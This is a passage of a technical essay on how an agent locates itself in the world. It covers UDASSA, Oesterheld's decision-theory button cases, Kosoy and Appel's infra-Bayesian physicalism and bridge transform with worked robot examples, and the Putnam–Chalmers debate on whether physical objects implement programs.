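Now put eight robots in the universe, all in exactly the same state. Eight different programs, each with its own coordinates, output the same string. Their weights add up:

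8 × 2^−40 = 2^−37.

The effective number of bits needed to specify the location has fallen from 40 to 37. In general, n robots among N locations get a weight of n/N, and if there were a robot at every location, specifying the location would take no bits. Doubling both the number of robots and the size of the universe leaves the weight unchanged. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, states the same rule in terms of resources: a universe's contribution to an observer's weight depends on the universe's own weight and the fraction of its resources that go into the observer.

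An agent that reasons this way can treat its existence as evidence. Given two equally simple theories of a universe this size, one with a single robot and one with eight, it favours the second by 8 to 1. Finney also used the rule to predict that the universe shouldn't be much bigger than it needs to be for humans to exist, and that there shouldn't be vastly more aliens than humans.

Coordinates aren't the only way to point at something, however. Suppose one of the eight robots stands beside the largest black hole in the universe, and "the robot beside the largest black hole" takes only 25 bits. The total weight is now

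2^−25 + 8 × 2^−40,

and the coordinates contribute about 0.02% of it. The seven other copies have become almost irrelevant. If the robot asks which of the eight it is, it should be 99.98% confident that it is the one beside the black hole, although all eight have identical memories and sensor readings.

Many people find this hard to accept. *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, points out that an observer's weight would change as it walked towards or away from a landmark, although it wouldn't feel any more or less real. Counting locations also gives a robot with thicker wires more weight, if the robot fills more locations.

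The choice of universal machine makes matters worse, because the shortest pointer might lead to a different robot on another machine. In ordinary prediction, the effect of the machine fades as data come in, but eight identical robots receive the same data, so no observation can correct the initial preference. Finney hoped that one machine would eventually prove to be the natural one, but Dai saw no sign of anything that could justify such a choice.

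### Do copies count?

Dai later abandoned UDASSA for reasons he gave in two messages from 2007, which he reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. He imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and will support your family if you win a game. The scientist throws a ten-sided die, and you must guess whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. The copies run identically, so they all give the same answer.

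If the ten results are ten equally weighted universes, one contains 91 copies of you and the other nine contain one each. A randomly drawn copy then has a 91% chance of being in the universe where the die landed on 0. Yet Dai would guess that it didn't land on 0, because that answer supports the family in nine of the ten universes. He concludes that the number of copies doesn't matter, and that the relevant weights are those of the outcomes your decision affects. One could keep the 91% as a probability and still bet against 0, since the family gets paid once per universe rather than once per copy, but the probability would then play no role in the decision.

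A commenter on the repost denies that UDASSA gives 91% and argues that the probability stays at 10%. Specifying which of 91 copies you are takes about 6.5 extra bits, which exactly cancels the gain from having 91 of them. The arithmetic is right if the shortest program first finds the group of copies and then selects one by number. If the program instead specifies a copy's coordinates directly, each copy takes as many bits to locate as a lone observer would, and copies add weight as they did in the example of the eight robots. The principle "copies count" therefore depends on how the shortest programs locate a copy, and the description complexity that would settle this is uncomputable.

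Finney reported another difficulty, which he also credited to Dai. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits at each quantum event. After k events with two outcomes each, there are 2^k branches, and it takes k bits to specify one. For a realistic k, an observer in such a universe seems to get almost no weight. A theory with a single world and genuine randomness does no better, because Hutter's accounting includes the bits needed to specify the random outcomes that the observer records. The only universe that clearly does better is one in which a short program generates events that merely look random. Finney found this really weird, since it would mean that everything in our lives followed from a small seed.

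UDASSA also gives little guidance to an agent that is about to change, because it assigns weights to moments without connecting one moment to the next. If a technician will copy the robot tonight, each of tomorrow's robots has a weight, but UDASSA has no rule for which of them today's robot should expect to be. Dai set this question aside in 1998, arguing that probabilities of the form "I will observe X" can't be tested.

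### Absurd rules that cost almost nothing extra

Counting the length of the locating rule as part of a hypothesis's complexity eliminates Bensinger's apricot hypothesis. If the rule has to link each atom separately to a piece of the data, it is at least as long as the data, while real physics and its locating rule are far shorter together.

Hutter considers another strange pair. Its world is a program that runs every possible program in parallel and so generates all computable universes. Its locating rule contains the whole of ordinary physics, finds the universe that obeys it, and then finds the observer there. He shows that this pair is longer than the ordinary one by only a fixed number of bits, so minimising the total length does little to determine what belongs to the world and what belongs to the rule. This doesn't affect prediction, because both pairs imply the same data, but it matters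 a great deal to an agent that wants more diamonds whether "the world" is one universe or all of them.

The separation helps at least partly with the towel over the camera. In Hutter's scheme, q generates the universe without using s, so a law of physics that changes when the camera goes dark would need its own long description of the camera. But s can contain the exception instead, and there a clause such as "once all pixels are black, report something different" is as short as it was for AIXI. An agent that cares only about its percepts is then no better off than AIXI, but one that cares about the people in the next building is, because their physics doesn't change in this hypothesis.

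Simulated worlds are a further source of cheap rules, since whoever runs the simulation may have stored the robot's data somewhere easy to find.

### Which structures count as the agent

All these proposals assume that one can tell whether a rule has located the agent. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Naturalized Induction – A Challenge for Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that decisions can depend on this judgement and that there may be no right answer.

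In one of his cases, One Button Per World, there are two possible worlds, each containing a similar agent in a room with a button. Pressing the button produces 1 unit of value in world 1 and −50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 is you. If the agent in world 2 would also be you, you can't tell which world is real, and if the two worlds are equally likely, the expected value of pressing is (1 − 50)/2 = −24.5. If the agent in world 2 isn't you, you know from your own existence that world 1 is real, so the value of pressing is 1. The two calculations use the same physical facts and differ only in whether you count the agent in world 2 as yourself.

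His other case, One Button Per Agent, puts both agents in the same world. Here the two leading theories of rational choice can recommend different actions. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, and causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. If you might be either agent, you shouldn't press under either theory. If you are certain you are agent 1, pressing your button causes only the gain of 1, so causal decision theory favours pressing. But if the other agent's choice closely tracks yours, your pressing is evidence that it presses too, for a total of −49, so evidential decision theory favours not pressing.

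Oesterheld suspects that statements about which algorithm a physical process implements are neither true nor false, because no test could settle them. He considers matching processes to programs by their outputs but doubts that this is enough. Two sorting methods can return the same list for every input but work differently inside.

UDASSA offers a partial reply, because it replaces the yes-or-no judgement with a weight that falls as the program needed to find the observer gets longer. Rice's wiki applies it to a computer that simulates a brain in encrypted form, so that its data look random without the key. If the key exists elsewhere in the universe, a program can fetch it and decode the brain. In a universe with 2^40 locations, it might take 40 bits to locate the computer and 40 to locate the key, which gives the encrypted brain a weight of 2^−80. If the universe has never contained a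 key, as with a brain claimed to exist in the atoms of a brick wall, the program has to include one itself, and the weight becomes negligible.

UDASSA can determine how much an exact copy counts, but Oesterheld's agents are only similar. UDASSA compares strings, so somebody must first choose a format for encoding an observer, and that choice requires the same judgement that Oesterheld worried about. For example, if two robots differ in a single memory cell, whether they count as one observer or two depends on whether the format includes that cell.

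Oesterheld himself suggests adding a fictional computation, outside physics, to every world model and having the agent pretend to be that computation, so that there is no need to look for the agent in the world. The computation has no causal effects, but its output correlates with what physical agents do, and an evidential reasoner can use those correlations to choose the output. In One Button Per Agent, the agent then doesn't press the button, which is the result Oesterheld wants. However, the agent can no longer learn anything from its own existence. In One Button Per World, it refuses to press even if world 2 very obviously contains no implementation of it. Causal decision theory can't use the method without a new definition of causation, because every choice would look equally good if the output had no effects.

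Dai replied in the comments that his updateless decision theory, for which he had given up UDASSA, already worked this way. In that theory, an agent's options are statements of the form "this source code implements this policy", where a policy maps every possible input to an output. The agent doesn't need to know its address, but it must work out how each possible world would differ if its source code implemented one policy instead of another.

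## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: the agent looks for its own program

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in 2021, the agent is again its source code. The theory uses the question of how the world would differ if that code behaved differently to test whether the agent is in the world at all. Each hypothesis describes the physical universe without reference to any observer, and also includes beliefs about what programs output. An operation called the bridge transform then derives which programs the universe runs. If the robot's program is G, and a hypothesis implies that the universe runs G on the input "red", that hypothesis predicts that the robot will see a red room.

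### Beliefs as sets of distributions

A Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a probability, and most guarantees about its learning assume that one of the hypotheses is true. An agent inside its world can't rely on that assumption because, like Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, it is too small to hold a full model of that world. Errors about one part of the world can then distort what it learns about another. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a stream of bits. The even-numbered bits follow a pattern that the agent could learn, but none of its hypotheses matches the odd-numbered bits. The agent may never settle on the right pattern for the even-numbered bits, because a hypothesis that is wrong about them can end up with a higher probability by fitting the odd-numbered bits slightly better.

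Infra-Bayesianism lets the agent leave the odd-numbered bits unspecified. Its belief is an unweighted set of probability distributions, and it judges each policy by the worst expected result across the set. As long as the true distribution is in the set, the agent can expect to do at least that well.

Suppose a robot believes only that the probability of a door being locked lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If it tries the door, it loses 3 units if the door is locked and nothing otherwise. If it goes round, it loses 1.5 units. Trying the door could have an expected loss as high as 1.8, so the robot goes round. If it had instead averaged the set and used 0.4, it would have calculated an expected loss of 1.2 and tried the door. But that average is a single distribution, so it doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the expected loss across the set. If the true probability is 0.6, the expected loss is 1.8,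 not 1.2.

The idea is older than its use in AI. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set, Peter Walley built a general theory of probability around these sets, and the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences. Kosoy and Appel combined the idea with reinforcement learning theory, including bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns. They also worked out how to update on evidence without abandoning earlier plans, although Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reported that infra-Bayesian agents do better than classical ones in the worst case.

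The physicalist version needs a slightly more general kind of set. Kosoy and Appel define a contribution as an assignment of non-negative weights that add up to at most 1, so an ordinary distribution is a contribution with a total of exactly 1. A belief Θ is a closed, convex set of contributions. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. The set must also be downward closed, which means that if it contains a contribution, it contains every smaller one. With results measured as losses, the value of a belief is

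Θ(L) = max over θ in Θ of Σ_x θ(x) · L(x),

where L(x) is the loss if x is the case. The smaller contributions don't make the agent more pessimistic, because removing weight can't raise an expected loss when losses are never negative. The theory needs them because the bridge transform deletes weight.

### Programs, physics and a joint belief

The agent considers a finite set of programs, R, whose outputs come from a finite alphabet, Σ. A computational universe, y, assigns an output to every program in R, and

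Γ = Σ^R

is the set of all such assignments. Each program comes with its input already supplied, so G(red) and G(green) count as two programs. If R contains only these two and each outputs "left" or "right", Γ has four elements, which are the robot's four possible policies. A larger R would also include programs that have nothing to do with the robot, such as a test for whether some long number is prime.

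Most elements of Γ are mathematically false. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 restatement of the theory, illustrates this with 7 × 9, for which Γ may include one computational universe where the answer is 63 and another where it is 42. An agent with limited computing power needs the false elements because it hasn't yet worked out which ones are false. Even programs that never halt get an output in every y. Kosoy and Appel first worried about this, then realised it does no harm, because no physical event could ever contradict the invented output.

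A hypothesis also includes Φ, a finite set of physical states, each of which can be a whole history of the universe. Γ is the same for every hypothesis, but each hypothesis has its own Φ. One might describe the coloured room in terms of paint and hands, and another in terms of atoms or quantum fields. A physicalist hypothesis is the pair (Φ, Θ), where Θ is a belief over Γ × Φ. Each contribution in Θ assigns weights to pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. At least one contribution must have weights that add up to exactly 1.

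Θ has to tie the agent's beliefs about mathematics to its beliefs about physics, or the agent could never establish that the universe was running any program. For example, someone who types a long multiplication into a calculator doesn't know the product or which digits will appear on the screen, but does know that they will match. The corresponding Θ gives no weight to pairs in which the product and the digits differ.

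### Would the world look different?

According to Kosoy and Appel, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. This counterfactual is an assumption about mathematics and requires no intervention in the world. To suppose that G(red) is "left", the agent keeps only the contributions in Θ that put no weight on computational universes where G(red) is "right". It then does the same for "right" and compares what the two remaining sets imply about physics.

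Consider a robot in a red room. For simplicity, let G(red) be the only program, so Γ = {left, right}. The agent is completely uncertain which output is correct. The physical record of the day is either "left hand up", "right hand up" or "never switched on". The factory fails to switch on 30% of its robots, regardless of what G would have done. The record is therefore "never switched on" with probability 0.3, whatever G(red) is. With probability 0.7, it is "left hand up" if G(red) is "left" and "right hand up" if G(red) is "right".

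The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities:

min(0.7, 0) + min(0, 0.7) + min(0.3, 0.3) = 0.3.

A program is unrealized if the physical state doesn't depend on its output. Kosoy and Appel prove that for a single program with two possible outputs, if the agent is completely uncertain which is correct, the overlap is the highest probability that the program is unrealized. Here the program has at most a 0.3 probability of being unrealized. The table shows this case between the two extremes.

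| Robot | Record if G(red) is "left" | Record if G(red) is "right" | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always switched on | left hand up: 1 | right hand up: 1 | 0 |
| Sometimes never switched on | left hand up: 0.7; never switched on: 0.3 | right hand up: 0.7; never switched on: 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Never switched on | never switched on: 1 | never switched on: 1 | 1 |

If the overlap is 0, anyone who could read the record would know G's output, so the universe certainly runs the program. If the overlap is 1, the record carries no information about the output, and the program may be unrealized with probability 1. A toy robot with a spring that always raises its left hand at noon would also have an overlap of 1, because the hand would go up whatever G's output was.

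Noise also produces overlap. Suppose the robot is always on but its motors are faulty, so it raises the hand G chose with probability 0.9 and the other hand with probability 0.1. The overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. We can describe this robot as following G with probability 0.8 and tossing a fair coin with probability 0.2, and G may be unrealized when it tosses the coin. The robot's chip ran G every time, but the record in this example contains only hands. If Φ also included the voltages in the chip, the two distributions would not overlap. A more detailed description of the same events can therefore show that more programs are running.

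### The definition of the bridge transform

The overlap is easy to compute for one program, but it doesn't apply directly to a large Γ, where physics may settle some facts about programs and leave others open. The bridge transform handles the general case by adding a third item, α, to each pair (y, x). This is the set of computational universes that the physical state leaves possible, so it is an element of 2^Γ, the set of all subsets of Γ.

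If every computational universe in α gives G(red) the same output, the physical state determines that output and G(red) is instantiated. If α contains both outputs, G(red) isn't instantiated. In an intermediate case, G(red) and G(green) can both be in R while α contains only the two policies that raise the same hand in both rooms. The physical state then determines that the two outputs are equal, but not what they are.

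For a hypothesis Θ, the bridge transform Br(Θ) is the set of all contributions ω on Γ × 2^Γ × Φ that meet two conditions.

1. ω gives weight only to triples (y, α, x) in which y is an element of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the following procedure yields a member of Θ: replace each y with s(y), delete the weight of every triple in which s(y) is not in α, and then drop α from the triples that remain.

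In Kosoy and Appel's notation, elΓ is the set of pairs (y, α) with y ∈ α. The conditions are then

supp ω ⊆ elΓ × Φ, and

pr_{Γ×Φ} χ_{elΓ×Φ} (s × id)_∗ ω ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ.

Here supp ω is the set of triples with positive weight, (s × id)_∗ makes the replacement, χ deletes weight outside elΓ × Φ, and pr drops α.

The first condition rules out contradictions. If physics has narrowed the possibilities down to α, the correct computational universe must be in α. The second condition ensures that α isn't too large. If α contains two computational universes, the physical state is not supposed to depend on which is correct, so swapping one for the other while keeping the physical state fixed should give something the original hypothesis still allows.

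The robot that sometimes stays off shows how the second condition works. Consider the contribution with

- weight 0.7 on (left, {left}, left hand up), and
- weight 0.3 on (left, {left, right}, never switched on).

This represents the program as running in the robots that somebody switched on and as unrealized in the rest. In both triples, y is in α. Now let s turn "left" into "right". In the first triple, "right" is not in {left}, so that triple's weight disappears. The second becomes (right, never switched on) with weight 0.3. The hypothesis allows this, because "never switched on" has a probability of 0.3 when G(red) is "right", and the total may be below 1. If s instead leaves "left" unchanged, the result is exactly the distribution the hypothesis gives for "left". The contribution therefore belongs to Br(Θ).

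Suppose we try to make the program unrealized in the working robots too, by putting the weight of 0.7 on (left, {left, right}, left hand up). When s turns "left" into "right", no weight is lost, and the result puts 0.7 on (right, left hand up). The hypothesis gives that pair no weight, so the attempt fails. Only the 0.3 that the two distributions share can go to triples in which α contains both outputs.

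The 0.3 is an upper limit because Br(Θ) also contains a contribution in which α is {left} for the switched-off robots, so that G(red) runs in them too. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a more detailed description might reveal a hidden process that depends on G's output. An agent can therefore be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't, which restricts what the agent can want. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* constructs a second version, the conservative bridge transform, which lets an agent also conclude that a program isn't running.

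The existence of two versions raises the question of why anyone should accept this definition. Kosoy and Appel explain the definition as the freedom to change mathematics wherever physics doesn't depend on it, but they write that this idea didn't lead them to the definition and that its justification lies mostly in its mathematical properties. The 2025 restatement leaves for future work a proof that only one bridge transform satisfies some natural list of requirements. Without such a proof, the worked examples show only that the definition gives sensible answers in simple cases, and another definition might too.

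### Why a single distribution fails

It is natural to ask whether one could do all this with ordinary probabilities. Take the robot that nobody ever switches on, and suppose the agent gives each output of G(red) a probability of 0.5. Its hypothesis is now a single distribution, along with the smaller contributions below it. It has weight 0.5 on (left, never switched on) and 0.5 on (right, never switched on). G clearly isn't running, so one would like to give weight 0.5 to each of these triples:

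- (left, {left, right}, never switched on)
- (right, {left, right}, never switched on)

But the function s can turn "right" into "left" and leave "left" alone. Both halves then end up on the pair (left, never switched on), giving it a total weight of 1. The hypothesis allows that pair only 0.5, so the contribution fails the second condition. Among contributions whose weights add up to 1, only those in which α is {left} or {right} pass, so G counts as running in a robot that has never had power.

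With complete Knightian uncertainty, the same attempt succeeds. The belief then includes one distribution in which G(red) is certainly "left" and another in which it is certainly "right", so either pair can have a weight of 1. One can meaningfully ask whether physics depends on the output only if the agent's uncertainty about the output takes this form.

In Kosoy's summary, all programs are "more or less" always running under Bayesian hypotheses. The qualification is needed because contributions with a total weight below 1 can still leave G out. If the agent is certain of the output, there is no such exception. For example, if a hypothesis excludes every answer to 7 × 9 except 63, no α can contain a computational universe with a different answer, so 7 × 9 counts as instantiated whatever happens in the physical world. This is true of sets as well as single distributions, and it is one reason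 people dispute whether running a program is an objective matter.

### From "G runs on red" to "I see red"

We can now put G(green) back into R. Under one hypothesis the robot wakes in a red room, and the hand it raises is the output of G(red). If the record shows the left hand up, α can contain only the two policies that raise the left hand in a red room. These policies agree on G(red) but not on G(green), so G(red) is instantiated and G(green) need not be. Under a second hypothesis the room is green, and by the same reasoning G(green) is instantiated and G(red) need not be. The first hypothesis therefore predicts that the robot will see red, and the second that it will see green.

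Neither hypothesis contains a bridge rule. Instead, if anything in the universe depends on what G does when its input is "red", the physicalist agent counts "red" as one of the things it observes there. The robot's computer is now a better candidate than a clump of dust in outer space, because the dust would be the same whatever G output.

The same test determines how evidence affects the agent's decisions. Suppose the robot has seen red and is deciding which hand to raise. Under the green-room hypothesis, nothing needs to depend on G(red), so what the robot does on seeing red makes no difference. Only the red-room hypothesis affects the decision. The agent chooses a complete policy in advance and never discards a hypothesis, but in practice it acts much as if it had learned that the room is red.

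The agent has to apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately before it averages them. Suppose the robot's motors are wired normally in one hypothesis, so that the left hand goes up when G chooses left, and crossed in the other. Each hypothesis implies that G is running, since the hand's movement depends on the output. If the agent first mixed the two in equal parts, either output would raise the left hand with probability 0.5. The distributions for the two outputs would then overlap completely, and the mixture would no longer imply that G is running. After transforming each hypothesis, Kosoy and Appel drop its physical states and combine the results according to the prior. Dropping the physical states removes the need to translate between atoms in one hypothesis and quantum fields in another, because every result is now about Γ.

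*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the same construction to a somewhat richer agent, which consists of a policy and a memory tape and interacts with a quantum-mechanical environment. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy, and the bridge transform determines which copies of it are instantiated and which observations are on their tapes.

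### How the agent knows its source code

An agent can look for G only if it knows what G is, but G doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself. Such a copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Programmers avoid this regress with a quine, which *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes* (Chandra, Liu et al., 2025) defines as a deterministic program that prints itself. An English example is the instruction "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks", followed by the same instruction in quotation marks. Anyone who follows the instruction produces a copy of the whole text.

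A program can build its own text in this way and pass it to another routine instead of printing it. G can therefore contain a routine that takes G's source code and tests whether a given universe runs it. The agent can do this without observing its hardware, unlike Bensinger's AI, which finds its transistors by examining them.

Human beings don't know their own source code. Kosoy answers that a person who wants to reason this way can follow a procedure that has access to its own code, in effect running a physicalist agent inside themselves. Someone who only wants to assess how well another agent reasons needs to know that agent's code, but the agent doesn't need to know it.

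### Whether the bridge rule's cost disappears

Kosoy and Appel conclude that physicalist hypotheses incur no penalty for a bridge rule and should therefore be faster to learn. Their conclusion depends on how many bits a hypothesis needs to relate G to physics.

Suppose the laws of physics are a short program, T, which computes the next state of the universe from the current one, and that R includes both T and G. When T computes what happens inside the robot's chip, it in effect runs G. But if Θ treats the outputs of T and G(red) as independent, the agent can suppose that G(red) is "right" while T's output still has the robot raising its left hand. The physical world then looks the same whatever G(red) is, so the test doesn't find G. To find it, the agent needs a Θ that excludes such combinations.

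If general mathematical reasoning is enough to exclude them, the tie may take few bits beyond the laws. But if the hypothesis has to list which voltages in which transistors correspond to which steps of G, that list is a bridge rule. Filan asked how much work it takes to specify these ties. Kosoy answered that the prior should allow for one kind of tie, another kind or none, and that the agent would use evidence to narrow them down. This explains how an agent could learn the right tie, but not how long that would take.

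Calculating the cost requires a definite prior, which Kosoy and Appel didn't define. Kosoy described to Filan how to adapt Solomonoff's prior by letting the programs consult an oracle, an outside source of answers, and giving the agent Knightian uncertainty about those answers. The original article contains no proof that physicalist agents learn faster than Cartesian ones. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still described the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest gap in the theory.

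### The towel over the camera

The case against the towel hypothesis is stronger, because it holds even if the tie between G and physics takes many bits to specify. It assumes only that a hypothesis can't refer to the robot's camera in a few bits. AIXI's environment programs could, because they had already computed the pixels, but a physicalist hypothesis has to describe the camera in terms of particles and fields.

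Since a physicalist hypothesis also covers programs, the exception could instead make the fine-structure constant change once the universe runs G on a history that ends with a black frame. This version requires a description of G instead of the camera. Kosoy and Appel estimate that such an exception adds about as many bits as the agent's own source code.

If the shorter of the two descriptions takes 1,000 bits, the doubt that was worth about 95 units of reward to AIXI is worth less than 10^−298 units here. The robot therefore has no reason to seek out the dark or avoid it.

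This protection gets weaker as G gets shorter, and Kosoy and Appel note that intelligent agents with bounded computing power don't need complex source code. What the robot has learned doesn't make G longer, because it is part of the history that G receives as input. The towel would therefore be a bigger problem for a learning algorithm with a very short program than for one with a long program, although even a 100-bit program would make the exception 2^100 times less likely than it is for AIXI.

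### What remains of the boundary

Kosoy and Appel still begin by fixing a finite set of actions, A, a finite set of observations, O, and a time horizon, N. But A and O, which define a Cartesian agent's channels, now describe the inputs and outputs of G. Nothing in Φ has to be labelled as a sensor or a motor.

When the technician fits the camera that swaps red and green, the physicalist agent can consider a hypothesis in which the walls are unchanged and the new camera causes the chip to run G on "red" in a green room. The bridge transform derives the new input from the physics of the camera, just as it derived the old one.

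Somebody still has to decide which program is G. Abel and colleagues' example of a learning program built on a neural network applies here too, since G could be the whole network or only its last few layers. G's observations are camera frames in the first case and the outputs of the earlier layers in the second, and the agent searches the universe for a different program in each.

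## Whether it is a fact which programs a universe runs

The physicalist agent finds itself by checking whether a universe runs its program G, so the method works only if that question has a definite answer. Philosophers of mind have argued about such questions since the 1980s, because many of them think anything running the right program has a mind. Some have concluded that an ordinary rock runs every program. If they are right, G runs in every clump of dust, and the agent learns nothing about where it is by looking for G.

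### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule that fixes which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) goes through the argument step by step. Putnam assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because gravity and radiation from its surroundings keep changing it. A rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 can therefore be divided into seven distinct one-minute stages, s₁ to s₇. To match an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, we can define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. A similar labelling works for any automaton without inputs.

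Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that one could describe the wall behind him as running the word processor Wordstar. The philosopher Shagrir points out that these arguments imply that a human being and a rock have the same functional organization.

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock only happens to go from A to B. In a real implementation, the object would go to B however it had come to be in A, but a slightly different gust of wind could have sent the rock somewhere else. The automaton may also have states that it never enters on this run. If its rule takes C to D, there must be a fact about what the rock would do in C, which Putnam's labels don't specify. Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states, so he doesn't object that the labels are unnatural.

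Chalmers then shows that a rock avoids both objections if it has a clock (a part that goes reliably through a fixed sequence) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). Such a rock implements every automaton that takes no inputs. He concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, since their behaviour never branches. Even with inputs, an object that has a dial and a record of all its past inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour as the object. In one of his examples, a machine tests whether a number is prime and then prints zero whatever the answer. A device that only prints zeros counts as implementing that machine if it has a dial and a record of its inputs.

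Chalmers responds by requiring internal structure. The state becomes a list of components, each in its own region of the object, and the components must affect one another as the program specifies. An object could fake this only if every component recorded the entire previous state. A fake with three components triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. No such object could exist in practice, but Chalmers admits that it is logically possible and that his definition would wrongly count it as running the program. He suggests also requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

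Some critics reject the appeal to counterfactuals altogether. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker result than Putnam's: over a finite time, every open system goes through the states that an automaton actually visits during a run, called the run's trace. If only the trace matters, Chalmers's reply fails. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin. If someone cuts a wire in an idle part of the machine, some counterfactuals about the machine become false, but it is hard to believe that its conscious experience changes.

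### A different counterfactual

The bridge transform also relies on counterfactuals. The physicalist agent considers what the world would look like if G's output were different, whereas Chalmers considers what the object would do in another physical state or with another input.

Suppose a clump of dust drifts under gravity and starlight. Following Putnam, one could label the stages of its drift so that they match the states of the robot's chip on a day when it sees red. But the dust would drift the same way whether G(red) was "left" or "right", so its drift is no evidence that G is running, however the stages are labelled. On Chalmers's definition, an object implements an automaton if some suitable mapping exists, so a critic can search for perverse ones. The bridge transform uses only the hypothesis Θ, so the critic has no mapping to choose.

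A critic could instead propose a contrived hypothesis, such as one in which the dust drifts north if G(red) is "left" and south if it is "right". Under that hypothesis the dust does run G, and the definition allows this. But Putnam's labels did not change the physics, whereas this hypothesis adds a dependence to it, which takes extra bits to specify and so lowers the hypothesis's prior probability. The reply to the rock objection therefore depends partly on probability, and it is only as good as the simplicity prior. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests measuring how contrived such a dependence is by the complexity of G's source code relative to the physical hypothesis, but this suggestion is still informal.

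The physicalist test also differs from Chalmers's in how it treats idle machinery. Suppose the robot is in a red room and someone cuts the circuit that would have handled green ones. By Chalmers's standard, the chip no longer implements all of G. The bridge transform deals with each input separately, so G(red) is still instantiated as long as the hand still depends on it. This fits Maudlin's intuition, but a bare trace is still not enough. A film that showed the robot's day by pure chance would have the right trace but would not instantiate G(red), because the film would be the same whatever G(red) was.

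Chalmers's zero-printing machines have identical final outputs, so the test can't distinguish them by those outputs for someone who knows this. But the set R can also contain programs for the intermediate steps, such as a check of whether 7 divides 91. The prime tester's memory depends on the results of these checks, unlike the simpler device's. The test can therefore detect the difference in internal structure by which smaller programs are running, and the agent doesn't have to assign each of them its own region of space. This avoids a problem Chalmers raises with his own definition, which is hard to apply to computers that move data around in memory.

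Shagrir worries that one system may implement several complex automata at once, which would seem to give it several minds. Chalmers accepts that one system can have more than one mind. The physicalist agent can accept this too, because it looks only for G, whatever else the same hardware computes.

### Whether the answer depends on who is asking

Chalmers calls implementation "perfectly objective". Kosoy and Appel are less sure about their own version, because Θ is an agent's belief, and the physical world counts as having settled whatever mathematics Θ asserts, as it did with 7 × 9. In general, if Θ gives weight only to computational universes in some set F, then for every triple (y, α, x) with positive weight in the bridge transform,

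α ⊆ F.

This follows because, if α contained some y′ outside F, the definition would let us replace y with y′ while keeping x, and the result would put weight on a pair that Θ excludes.

Two agents can therefore disagree about the same robot, even though neither believes that anyone ever switched it on. One doesn't know what G(red) is and allows that the universe may not be running it. The other has worked out that G(red) is "left" and must conclude that the universe is running it. Kosoy and Appel prove that narrowing a hypothesis can only narrow its bridge transform, so once an agent must conclude that a program is running, learning more can't change that conclusion. Defining the objective answer as the one that agents would reach if they knew everything doesn't help. An agent that knew the output of every program in R would find all of them instantiated in every universe, including an empty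 one, so the criterion is useful only to agents that are ignorant of some mathematics.

Kosoy and Appel tentatively reply that the agent's knowledge is also part of the world. If an agent has learned that G(red) is "left", its physical memory now contains that fact, so the physical universe has settled it. A second agent that knows the first is a rational physicalist must agree that, if the first learns Θ, the facts Θ asserts are physically settled. Kosoy and Appel conclude only that the matter is "possibly" objective in some sense.

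The reply works best for facts that an agent has learned in the universe under discussion. It is less convincing for a hypothesis about a universe where the agent never existed, since no memory there contains the fact. It also doesn't cover an agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each output of G(red). Such an agent doesn't know the output, so the output can't be read from its memory. Yet a probability of exactly 0.5 was enough to make G count as running in a robot that had never had power. In that case, whether G counts as running seems to depend on how the agent represents its ignorance.

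A version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem would help. Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior can't disagree about a probability once their estimates are common knowledge between them. Kosoy told Filan that the theorem doesn't cover Cartesian agents, because each defines its prior from its own point of view. Kosoy conjectured that physicalists in the same universe would satisfy a version of it, but nobody has proved this. Kosoy also hopes that facts about which programs run, and what they output, can serve as a common language for agents with different senses. But if two agents disagree about whether a program is running, they could share that language and the same loss function and still want different things.

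### Predictions, rewritten programs and repairs

Suppose a technician reads G's source code, proves in a few lines that G returns "left" when it receives "red", and writes "left" on a note. Nobody has run G. But if the technician is reliable, the note would have read "right" had G(red) been "right", so the bridge transform counts G(red) as instantiated. Filan asked Kosoy about a program that someone reasons about without running. Kosoy saw some relation to how the theory treats predictors, but offered no separate criteria for running a program and reasoning about it.

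A less reliable note gives an intermediate overlap, as the faulty motors did. If a statistician writes "left" because most robots of this model raise their left hands, the note doesn't depend on G(red) at all, and the overlap is 1.

A prediction can also establish how the outputs of several programs are related without establishing any one of those outputs. For example, the technician might prove only that G raises the same hand in red rooms as in green ones, and write "same". Kosoy and Appel call such programs entangled, and warn that sorting programs into running and not running is therefore only an approximation.

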